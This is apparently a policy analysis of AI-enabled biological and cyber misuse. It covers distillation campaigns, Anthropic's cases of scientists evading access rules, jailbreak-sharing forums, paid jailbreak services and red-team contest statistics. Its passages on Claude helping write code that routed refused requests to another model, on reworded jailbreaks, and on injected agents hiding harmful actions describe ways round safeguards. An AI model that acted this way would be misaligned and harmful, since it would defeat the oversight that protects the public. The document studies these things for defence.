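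State weapons programmes resemble the AI companies behind the distillation campaigns more closely than small groups or lone attackers do. Like those companies, they have salaried staff, budgets and managers who expect results year after year. The campaigns are good evidence that this sort of organisation can test a safeguard thousands of times, keep spare accounts ready and carry on after being exposed. They are much weaker evidence about small groups and lone attackers, who could buy the accounts but would have to sustain the effort without such an organisation behind them.

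Companies can also respond to pressure that wouldn't affect a terrorist. Alibaba, for example, has shares listed in New York and US business that it could lose. Uren thinks acting against named companies is a more promising deterrent than trying to dismantle the market, though he doubts Washington will risk its relations with Beijing to do it.

Copying could contribute to mass harm even if no attacker seeking to cause it gets past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges barely mention those subjects. Distillation copies the leading model's abilities without its safeguards. If the distilled model's developer then releases it for anyone to download, an attacker can use it without an account that could be banned. Stopping distillers is therefore worthwhile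 for safety as well as for business, although Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion.

Even these well-funded attackers sometimes gave up on a well-guarded model. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable. Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results, and Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is unusually direct evidence that safeguards can drive attackers to other models, since investigators normally have to guess why an attacker left. Someone seeking a weapon might also switch if a less guarded model were good enough, but Zhipu's retreat gives little reason to expect that person to stop if only the guarded model would do.

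## Biology research that evaded access rules

Developers defend worst-case design most often in biology, yet they have published very little about people who misuse models in that field. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of biological research done with Claude, which the company believes is the first such evidence published in the industry. The users were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's block on their countries. All their research was dual-use, meaning it could be used for both medicine and weapons, but Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

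### The five cases

| Research | Users and their route to Claude | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | Researchers planning work at a military institute; a covert platform for life scientists | Classifier blocked the grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher with a credible institution; US servers and a disguised email account | Only Claude's weakest models helped |
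| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | An applicant for work at a state-associated laboratory; a reseller | Classifier let the work through |
| An atlas of venom toxins | A researcher in a state-supported programme; evasion of the country block | Classifier let most of the work through |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme; evasion of the country block | Classifier let most of the work through |

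The chikungunya investigation began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a grant application. The virus causes fever and severe pain that can last for weeks or months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Vaccine developers can also use this kind of research. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute.

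It found that such requests normally went through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and used a service that keeps no record of conversations. The platform sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model, and its developer wrote a test that failed if any of them still reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a way to avoid needless refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days. Claude later edited write-ups of the chikungunya research that described it in more reassuring terms, so blocking the application had not stopped the project.

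The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. This type of bird flu kills roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between people. The research concerned changes that might help it spread among mammals. The researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help, and it credits the classifiers on its stronger models with keeping the researcher on the weaker ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not report that the researcher tried a stronger model and was refused. Price may also have played a part, since Haiku models are Anthropic's cheapest.

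In the orthopoxvirus case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. The classifier allowed this because the research aimed to weaken the virus, but Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful for strengthening one. The bird-flu researcher got weeks of clerical help rather than a complete research plan like this one, and the difference seems to have depended mainly on which topics the classifier covered.

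Some press coverage went further than Anthropic did. Vicens and Baptista (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that the company had broken up attempts to develop biological weapons. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. Even the suspicious details may have innocent explanations. The researcher who redesigned toxins told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in quarterly progress reports. This could have been meant to hide a weapons project, but scientists also hide unpublished work from competitors.

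### Classifiers for novices, cases about experts

Anthropic built the classifier in these cases to keep novices from recreating known weapons that could do catastrophic harm. The people it recorded were trained researchers, several with state links, who were mostly doing new research. The venom and toxin projects went largely unhindered, which Anthropic says was by design.

This mismatch doesn't show that novices are the wrong attackers to plan for. A novice who asks a forbidden question and gets a refusal leaves little to investigate or write up. Anthropic also looked specifically for professionals, by searching 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Such a search is unlikely to find a lone amateur. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the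 35 it found concerning, so the search can't be used to estimate the rate of dangerous research among professionals.

OpenAI seems to have encountered more amateurs. In June 2025 it was warning of "novice uplift" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Biology and terrorism experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI says it alerts the authorities when it considers a threat credible. It banned these users but did not report them.

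The few hundred people who asked are a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, and some were presumably curious or writing fiction. But novices were among them, and some got answers that alarmed experts, so safeguards aimed at novices guard against a real kind of attacker. The public learned about these exchanges from a newspaper, not from OpenAI's threat reports.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because this would block health researchers. If that account is right, concern about false positives influenced OpenAI's choices while it had direct evidence of misuse.

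A criminal case in India shows how broad the term "novice" is. Police arrested a Hyderabad doctor in November 2025, and prosecutors charged him and two other men in May 2026 with plotting a mass poisoning for handlers linked to Islamic State, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026). The poison was to be ricin, a toxin from castor seeds, and the doctor had allegedly turned his home into a laboratory, according to the Deccan Chronicle. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that he followed detailed instructions from his handler and also used search engines and ChatGPT for research, so ChatGPT may have added very little. The developers' frameworks would count him as a novice despite his medical degree, because their lower threshold covers anyone with a basic technical background, so safeguards for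 novices have to withstand people like him as well as teenagers.

Experiments also support designing safeguards with novices in mind. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the results don't show whether the same people could grow a virus.

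A trained researcher would probably lose less of a model's ability this way. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that models can write protocols and solve specific problems for people who know what to ask for. The researchers in Anthropic's cases knew what to ask for and had laboratories. This makes them more worrying than novices if any of them meant harm, but it also means they depended less on Claude.

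### How rarely anyone has tried

Counts of past biological attacks depend on what researchers include. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, counted 123 biological events, including plots and threats, involving ideologically motivated people outside governments between 1990 and 2020. The events killed 19 people and injured 59, and ricin was the most common agent. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives a narrower count of 33 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, cite 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. The only deaths in those incidents were the five caused by the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The three counts range from about one event every 18 months to about four a year.

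These counts rely on public sources, so they miss plots that governments kept secret. But a secret mass killing is hard to imagine, so the low number of deaths is probably about right.

Sceptics conclude that biological terrorism is rare because few people want to commit it and almost none can. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* makes both points, noting that few terrorists have considered biological agents and fewer still have made a serious effort to develop them. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, uses the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with scientists among its members and access to hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1995 it released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, in the crowded Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult had also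 wanted biological weapons.

One explanation for such failures is that written instructions are only a small part of the work. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI overrate written knowledge and underrate tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice) and the organisation needed to join the stages. A chatbot supplies mainly written knowledge. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds a reason to distrust the public debate. Most of the people who know the subject best work in laboratories or government and don't write about it publicly, which leaves the debate to advocacy groups with an incentive to stress the worst case.

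The dispute predates AI chatbots. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001) described one camp that thought a mass-casualty biological attack was only a matter of time and another that doubted this because of the historical record. No such attack has happened in the 25 years since, which favours the second camp, at least for the technology of those years.

### Whether one success is enough

The usual reply is that a single successful attack could outweigh all the failures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie quantify this using earlier research, which found that deaths from chemical and biological terrorism roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is about *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>. Attacks ten times as deadly are then about a third as likely (the square root of 10 is about 3.2), so each tenfold step up in size contributes roughly three times as many expected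 deaths as the step below it. Most of the expected deaths therefore come from attacks much larger than any on record, and a safeguard that stopped every small attack but no enormous one would prevent little of the expected harm.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the pattern among past attacks, most of which killed a handful of people or nobody, continues up to millions of deaths. Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests that it may not, because the cult had far more money and expertise than most terrorists and still killed only 13 people in the subway. A contagious disease could kill many more because it would spread without further effort from the attacker, but it is much harder to make than ricin. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tried to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, and asked six subject experts and five expert forecasters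 for their own figures. It concluded that such estimates still need better evidence for their assumptions.

The sceptics' argument is strongest on intent. AI doesn't obviously make more people want to start an epidemic, and if only a handful ever try, the yearly risk may stay small even if AI greatly improves their chances. The argument is weaker on ability, because past attackers had no model to answer their questions. If many of them failed for lack of knowledge, the historical record understates the future danger. The record is a better guide if what they lacked was practical skill, at least until automated laboratories make that skill less necessary. The evidence so far doesn't show which cause mattered more.

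The number of terrorist attacks also has little bearing on the researchers in Anthropic's cases, several of whom had links to states. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that at least one state biological weapons programme was active in most years of the last century, and that states used or may have used such weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000. The failures of cults and lone poisoners give a developer little reason to worry less about state programmes. However, a state programme has experts, laboratories and virus samples, and can run its own models, so denying it Claude would probably slow it down only a little.

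The possibility of one catastrophic success is a good reason to build safeguards before anyone has caught an attacker, but it doesn't show how much medical research is worth giving up for them. If it justified every restriction, it would justify blocking all of virology, and blocking a vaccine project can also lead to deaths. Anthropic evidently accepts that there is a limit, since it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

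### Why Anthropic wants to vet biologists

A classifier works only from text, and a scientist looking for a painkiller may spend months making the same requests as one looking for a paralysing agent. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told The New York Times that users don't announce, like comic-book villains, that they want to kill everybody. When the two scientists' requests match, a classifier will either stop both or help both, depending on how strict it is.

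Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access. It wants filters for the most dangerous content, checks on users and their institutions, and enough stored data to detect misuse later. Stored conversations also have some intelligence value, because the researchers in these cases sometimes revealed more about their programmes than they probably meant to.

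The five cases provide much stronger evidence that classifiers can't sort such users than that vetting can. After the bans, customers of the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through Anthropic's partners that store no data, an arrangement meant for legitimate customers. A vetted laboratory could share its access in the same way, deliberately or not. An honest applicant may also not know what the work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

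Insiders are another problem. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before prosecutors had charged him. Someone with that job would pass almost any credential check.

Vetting is still harder to evade than a country block, because an attacker needs a real laboratory's identity, not just a new email address. It should work best against novices, who usually have no institution to vouch for them. It also reduces how much a strict classifier obstructs legitimate research, since a vaccine laboratory that is repeatedly refused can apply for looser safeguards while the general public keeps the strict ones. This seems a better argument for trusted access than the hope that vetting will expose a weapons scientist posing as an ordinary researcher.

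OpenAI similarly offers its main models to vetted organisations that explain who they are and what they plan to do, according to its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. It directs those that need its most capable biology model to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that people who prevent and detect outbreaks need tools as powerful as the threats they face. It also has testers try to bypass all its biology defences as "a determined and well-resourced adversary might", according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, even though the main danger it described in 2025 was uplift to novices.

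The safeguards mostly burden researchers who don't qualify for special access. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for beneficial work, but the program is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, someone doing diabetes research complains that the safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. Another post says that small university laboratories often can't get the business accounts they would need, and that most life scientists on the service pay for personal ones. A few complaints are weak evidence of how common these problems are, but they fit what OpenAI acknowledges. Small laboratories in poor countries would presumably find it hardest to qualify, even when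 they are the closest to an outbreak.

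## Jailbreak-sharing communities and paid jailbreak services

Most of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases didn't need a jailbreak, but a novice who wants help with a known weapon probably would. The novice would most likely get one from somebody else. How easy that is depends on how many people make jailbreaks, how well the jailbreaks work and how quickly they spread.

### The first large count, 2022 to 2023

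Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts for *Do Anything Now* that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources included Reddit forums, prompt-sharing websites and Discord servers, which are chat communities that people join by invitation. They identified 1,405 prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly from users' labels.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. These 28 made up 3.5% of the accounts but contributed about 18% of the jailbreaks, if their prompts didn't overlap. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks in 250 days and soon adapted its methods from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

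The researchers then tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks. On GPT-3.5, the average prompt got an answer to a forbidden question 68.5% of the time, and the best one 99.8%. These rates overstate the jailbreaks' effect, because the model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. Many of the questions were mild, such as requests for legal advice, which OpenAI's rules restricted at the time. The jailbreaks made more difference on questions about illegal activity, raising the success rate from 5.3% to 51.7% on average, and to 100% for the best prompt.

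When OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the average success rate of jailbreaks fell by 85%, to 10.3%. The new version still answered about 42% of the questions when they were asked without a jailbreak, so using a well-known jailbreak had become worse than using none. It even refused to add one and one when the sum came with a familiar jailbreak, so the safeguard seems to have responded to the wording of the jailbreaks more than to the harm in the questions. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. They also found a less popular jailbreak that still worked 86.7% of the time without changes. Someone willing to look for a less popular jailbreak or slightly reword a known one could therefore still get most of the answers.

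### Why a 2025 study found rates of 1% to 3%

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) used software to monitor online communities from January to May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, the study had 198 jailbreaks, which it tested on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Where the software found them | Jailbreaks | Share of total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
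| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as the place where jailbreaks are developed before they spread to other sites. That may be true, but they had not yet used their software to trace a method from one site to another, so each site's share of the jailbreaks shows only where the software found them. The software also covered only public communities in English, and the researchers think the best methods probably stay in private channels.

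The success rates are low partly because of how the researchers calculated them. They rewrote each jailbreak in 71 ways and sent every version to all nine models, for a total of 639 combinations. The success rate is the share of those combinations that produced clearly harmful content. A jailbreak that worked every time, but only in one version on one model, would score less than 0.2%, even though someone could use it to reliably get harmful content from that model. The average jailbreak from Discord scored 2.8%, which means it succeeded in about 18 of its 639 combinations.

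The "clearly harmful" category also excludes the 44.9% of responses that the researchers classed as neutral, meaning that the model complied partly or ambiguously. If a tenth of those responses gave an attacker something useful, the overall success rate would rise from 2% to about 6.5%. The paper also reports rates of 11.3% and 16.9% for jailbreaks that the researchers scored as low and moderate risk, but doesn't explain how they fit with the 2% overall rate. The order of the platforms is therefore probably more reliable than the exact rates. The choice of model mattered more than the platform, with overall rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

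Models had probably become harder to jailbreak by 2025, but the thirtyfold difference in jailbreak effectiveness between the two studies doesn't measure by how much, because their tests differed. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the most popular families, in their original wording, on many mild questions. Gasmi and colleagues tested everything they found, including rewritten versions, and the rewriting may have broken methods that worked.

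### Who tries, and why

People who post jailbreaks are a small minority of those who try them. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened a near-representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% of those who answered the relevant questions, or 231 people, had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, about half of them only once. Since roughly a third of the adults screened were weekly users, this implies that about one British adult in eleven had tried it by mid-2024.

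Among people who tried to jailbreak a chatbot, 129 did so to explore its limits, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get specific information. Some gave more than one reason. Men and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about chatbots were overrepresented, but no characteristic reliably predicted who would try.

Grosse and Ebert defined jailbreaking broadly enough to include rewording a refused question, whether or not the rewording worked. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Some of the people counted as jailbreakers were trying to get past a mistaken refusal. The survey can't be used to estimate how many meant harm, because the researchers did not ask about that motive and few people would have admitted to it.

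In the survey, around two thirds of the people who had met a refusal tried to get around one, so a developer that detects an attempt has very little evidence that the person is dangerous. Banning everyone who tried to get around a refusal would remove about a quarter of the developer's regular users, most of whom would have been curious, bored or annoyed.

A study of chat logs also suggests that ordinary attempts are simple. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined data from 2.2 million conversations, some from hacking events and a site where people shared their wildest chats. The jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversation by measures such as vocabulary and predictability. The researchers inferred that there is a practical limit to how complex a jailbreak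 people come up with by themselves, and that developers aren't in an endless arms race with them.

Their definition of a jailbreak makes that inference unreliable. They counted a conversation as an attempt if toxicity-scoring software rated the user's messages above a threshold. This method may therefore count swearing at a chatbot as a jailbreak attempt but miss a polite request for a poison recipe under a cover story. The most capable attackers in the developers' threat reports made their requests look ordinary, so the method would have missed many of those requests.

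### Two services on sale in August 2026

People who can't or don't want to make a jailbreak can pay for access to a chatbot that supposedly doesn't need one. In August 2026, security companies described several such services aimed at criminals. One was MessiahGPT, which its sellers promoted for ransomware and phishing (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). Researchers published more about two others, Kriminal and Luciferus.

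| | Kriminal | Luciferus |
|---|---|---|
| Where it advertised | Its own public website and a cybercrime network | Its own website and a hacking forum |
| Monthly price | $12.99 to $99, plus a limited free tier | $35 to $75 on the forum; $22 to $47.14 on the website |
| Seller's claim | "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" | Its own model with 120 billion parameters |
| Researchers' view | Mainly jailbroken access to Grok | Perhaps built on Qwen (low confidence) |

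ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code of Kriminal's website lists Grok, xAI's model, as the main engine for all its chats. When the researchers asked the chatbot which model it was, it also answered Grok. In *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, Todd points out that the evidence about Claude is weaker. The code lists Claude for long documents, at 15 cents a message, but doesn't show how Kriminal got access to it, and the chatbot's answers did not confirm that Kriminal uses it.

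ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes (SiliconANGLE, *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak*, 2026), presents Kriminal as frontier AI for the price of a Netflix subscription, which seems exaggerated. The code lists versions of Grok 3, which was about a year and a half old by then, while the chatbot called itself Grok 4. Both point to the same company but to different models. ThreatDown also has something to sell, and its page advertises a report on AI crime with the warning "You have six months to prepare."

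Kriminal appears to be a small business. It claimed on its website to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Nobody has verified these numbers, but a seller is more likely to inflate them than understate them. If they are roughly right, most customers tried the service and left, possibly because its answers weren't much use. The researchers did not measure the quality of the answers.

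A seller on the Exploit forum offered Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports research on it by the security company Sophos, which could not verify the seller's claims about the model, its performance or its privacy. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models. When Sophos asked the cheapest tier for a simple program to take control of another computer, Luciferus returned code, but the researchers did not run it to check whether it worked.

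Prices on the website were about 37% lower than on the forum at all three levels. The consistent gap looks more like a discount than a mistake, although Sophos didn't explain it. Prices may have fallen since 2025, when sellers asked up to $5,000 for jailbroken tools, according to SC Media. But that was the top asking price, and the sources don't show what buyers paid then or now.

The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier service like Kriminal, also running on Grok, that someone advertised on a criminal forum in February 2025. ReliaQuest, another security company, likewise found that abusing an existing model is far more realistic for most criminals than building one, and that forum users now discuss purpose-built criminal models less often.

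The two services call for different responses from developers. Kriminal depends on Grok's safeguards continuing to fail and on its accounts staying open. It adds the same block of text to every customer's request, so xAI could in principle recognise that text and cut off all the customers at once. ThreatDown argues that such services are resilient because each supplier sees only a fragment of the operation, but the supplier of the main model sees the most important fragment. Luciferus couldn't be cut off this way if it really runs on a downloaded model. Better safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT wouldn't stop it and might send it more customers, but they can still prevent misuse of whatever Claude and ChatGPT do better than Qwen.

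Kriminal's customers are harder to account for when deciding which attackers to build safeguards against. They can be complete novices, but their requests reach the model with a professional's jailbreak already attached.

### How one method reaches many people

As with the 12,000 test requests sent to Claude, a low average success rate can hide the few methods that work, and sharing makes those few matter more. Suppose people post 1,000 jailbreaks, and one works 90% of the time while the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.09%, but if 5,000 people hear about the one that works, they will succeed 90% of the time when they use it. The developer needs to know how well the best available method works and how many people can find it.

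Jailbreaks that work seem to spread further. In Shen and colleagues' data, a typical small family of jailbreaks appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The largest families reached seven sources and 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average. The researchers suggest that effectiveness explains the difference, though in their tests the less popular jailbreaks were only slightly weaker on average. These figures count people who posted a jailbreak, and nobody has counted those who read one and used it. The potential audience was already large, since one Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

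Cyber Security News, summarising earlier research by Sophos, reported that members of criminal forums shared jailbreaks already public elsewhere, with little evidence that they invented new ones. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of people who make fake sexual images of others without consent, found a similar division of labour on 4chan, an anonymous message board. "Educators" were among the dominant participants there, and people discussed both jailbroken general-purpose models and downloadable ones. Creo and colleagues are optimistic about ordinary users, but warn that laypeople could copy more sophisticated jailbreaks developed by researchers.

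Publishing a jailbreak on a public site such as Reddit also exposes it to the developer. The family of prompts based on the original "Do Anything Now" prompt stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking it. But developers were sometimes slow to respond, and one of the five most effective prompts in that study had been online for more than 240 days. People who copy a jailbreak without understanding it can't fix it when it stops working, so they have to wait for someone to post a new version.

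Some jailbreakers keep their methods secret. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post their method publicly, to avoid detection. It still reached public websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Secrecy delayed its spread by a few months, during which the developer had less chance to notice the method and fix the weakness.

In July 2026, a month after the jailbreak claims against Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method. Without the method, outsiders can't confirm that the jailbreak exists, works reliably or is universal. Some doubt is reasonable because jailbreakers gain status from such claims. But they also have a good reason to withhold a real method, since publishing it would let anyone use it.

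If the claim is true, one skilled person can defeat the safeguard but novices can't yet, so a developer worried about novices still has time to act. The developer could ask for a private demonstration on questions it chooses, or pay for the method through a bounty. The time left depends on whether the jailbreaker shares the method with friends, sells it or loses control of it, and the developer would probably not find out that it had spread until strangers started using it.

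## Success rates in red-team tests

People rarely post jailbreaks that failed, so a forum can't show how often attacks on a model fail. Red-team tests record failures too, so their results can be used to calculate an attack success rate and the effort behind each success. In a public contest in November 2026, only 0.3% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, a leading model, succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. By late 2025, the British government's specialists had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These results are compatible because the contest figure measures single attempts by anyone who entered, while the institute's finding reflects what experts achieve when they persist.

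### Choices that shape the result

A red-team test's designer chooses who attacks, what they gain by succeeding, how long they have, what they try to get and who judges the answers. Any of these choices can change the success rate severalfold.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people attack models whose names it hides. It has paid out more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the new version offers $300,000. The UK institute employs specialists, who presumably get their salaries whether or not an attack works. In other tests, one AI model attacks another, which is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of thousands of times.

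An attacker who can respond to a refusal often does better than one who gets a single message. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compared 15 models. Against Claude Opus 4.5, single messages succeeded 2.2% of the time and longer conversations 11.2%. The rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, but it fell for three Amazon models.

The choice of requests matters at least as much. A test full of mild requests will produce a high success rate, as Shen and colleagues' test of community jailbreaks did, but that rate is little help in estimating how often requests about weapons would succeed. The UK institute often found it much easier to jailbreak the same system for other harmful requests than for biological ones.

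### One attempt and many

If each try has a 1% chance of success and earlier failures don't affect later tries, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 50% after 69 tries and 95% after 300, whether one attacker makes all the tries or many attackers make one each. If a better safeguard cuts the success rate to 0.1% per try, an attacker needs about 3,000 tries for the same 95% chance.

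Attacks on early models needed much less repetition. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in one of the UK institute's first tests, four models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100% of cases when the researchers repeated the same attack five times.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the same success rate per attempt can mean very different numbers of successful attackers. If 1,000 people each try 300 times and every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, about 950 of them will succeed at least once. If instead ten of them know a method that always works and the other 990 always fail, the success rate per attempt is still 1%, but only ten people succeed.

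Contest results look more like the second case. One set of totals on Gray Swan's tracker covers 4,508 red-teamers, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the safeguards with 2.8% of those messages. They averaged about 1,260 messages each. If everyone had sent that many, and each message had an independent 2.8% chance of working, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, or 26%, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the rest must have left early, but at 2.8% per message, a person needs to send only 11 messages to have a 26% chance of at least one success. So either most people gave up almost at once or they were much worse at jailbreaking than the people who succeeded, and probably both are true.

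Some models are also much harder to attack than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in a different kind of attack, which hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. An attempt succeeded if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all the tasks, its final reply didn't reveal this. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

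Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts on 37 tasks. If participants had spread these evenly across the tasks, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model on about 30 tasks. They broke it on 13. On many of the other 24, more attempts of the same kind would probably have achieved little.

Attackers succeed more often once they learn which methods work. In the same contest, successes against several models rose sharply at certain points, and Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found a working method at those points and begun reusing it. One participant contributed a whole family of nearly identical attacks, which worked on 21 of the contest's 41 tasks and on nine models. When the researchers reran attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so someone with such a method has better odds than one in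 200.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents. Just over 62,000 of the attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. When the researchers reused a selection of attacks from the contest, the success rate for most models approached 100% within ten tries.

Even the rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the 2026 contest could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. Dividing the 8,648 successes by all the attempts gives 3.2%, while dividing them by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. The researchers used all the attempts, which seems right for measuring effort, but rates from two contests are comparable only if both count attempts the same way.

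### Hours of expert work

Measuring how long a specialist needs to find a universal jailbreak avoids some of these problems. This includes the search for the method, which is the hard part, and excludes how often people reuse the method afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute counts a jailbreak as successful only if it reliably produces forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

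The institute's best-known comparison involves two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours, about forty times as long, in the second. The expert broke the first system with a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new method for the second. Part of the forty-fold difference therefore reflects how well known each system's flaws were, because the ten minutes excludes whatever time somebody else spent discovering the public weakness.

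The institute doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different companies. It also found that the safeguards of two recent models from different providers took very different amounts of time to break for the same kind of request. So the comparison is good evidence that a company can make its safeguards much harder to break, but weak evidence that the industry has done so. The institute attributes the difference mainly to how much effort companies put into defence, and found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

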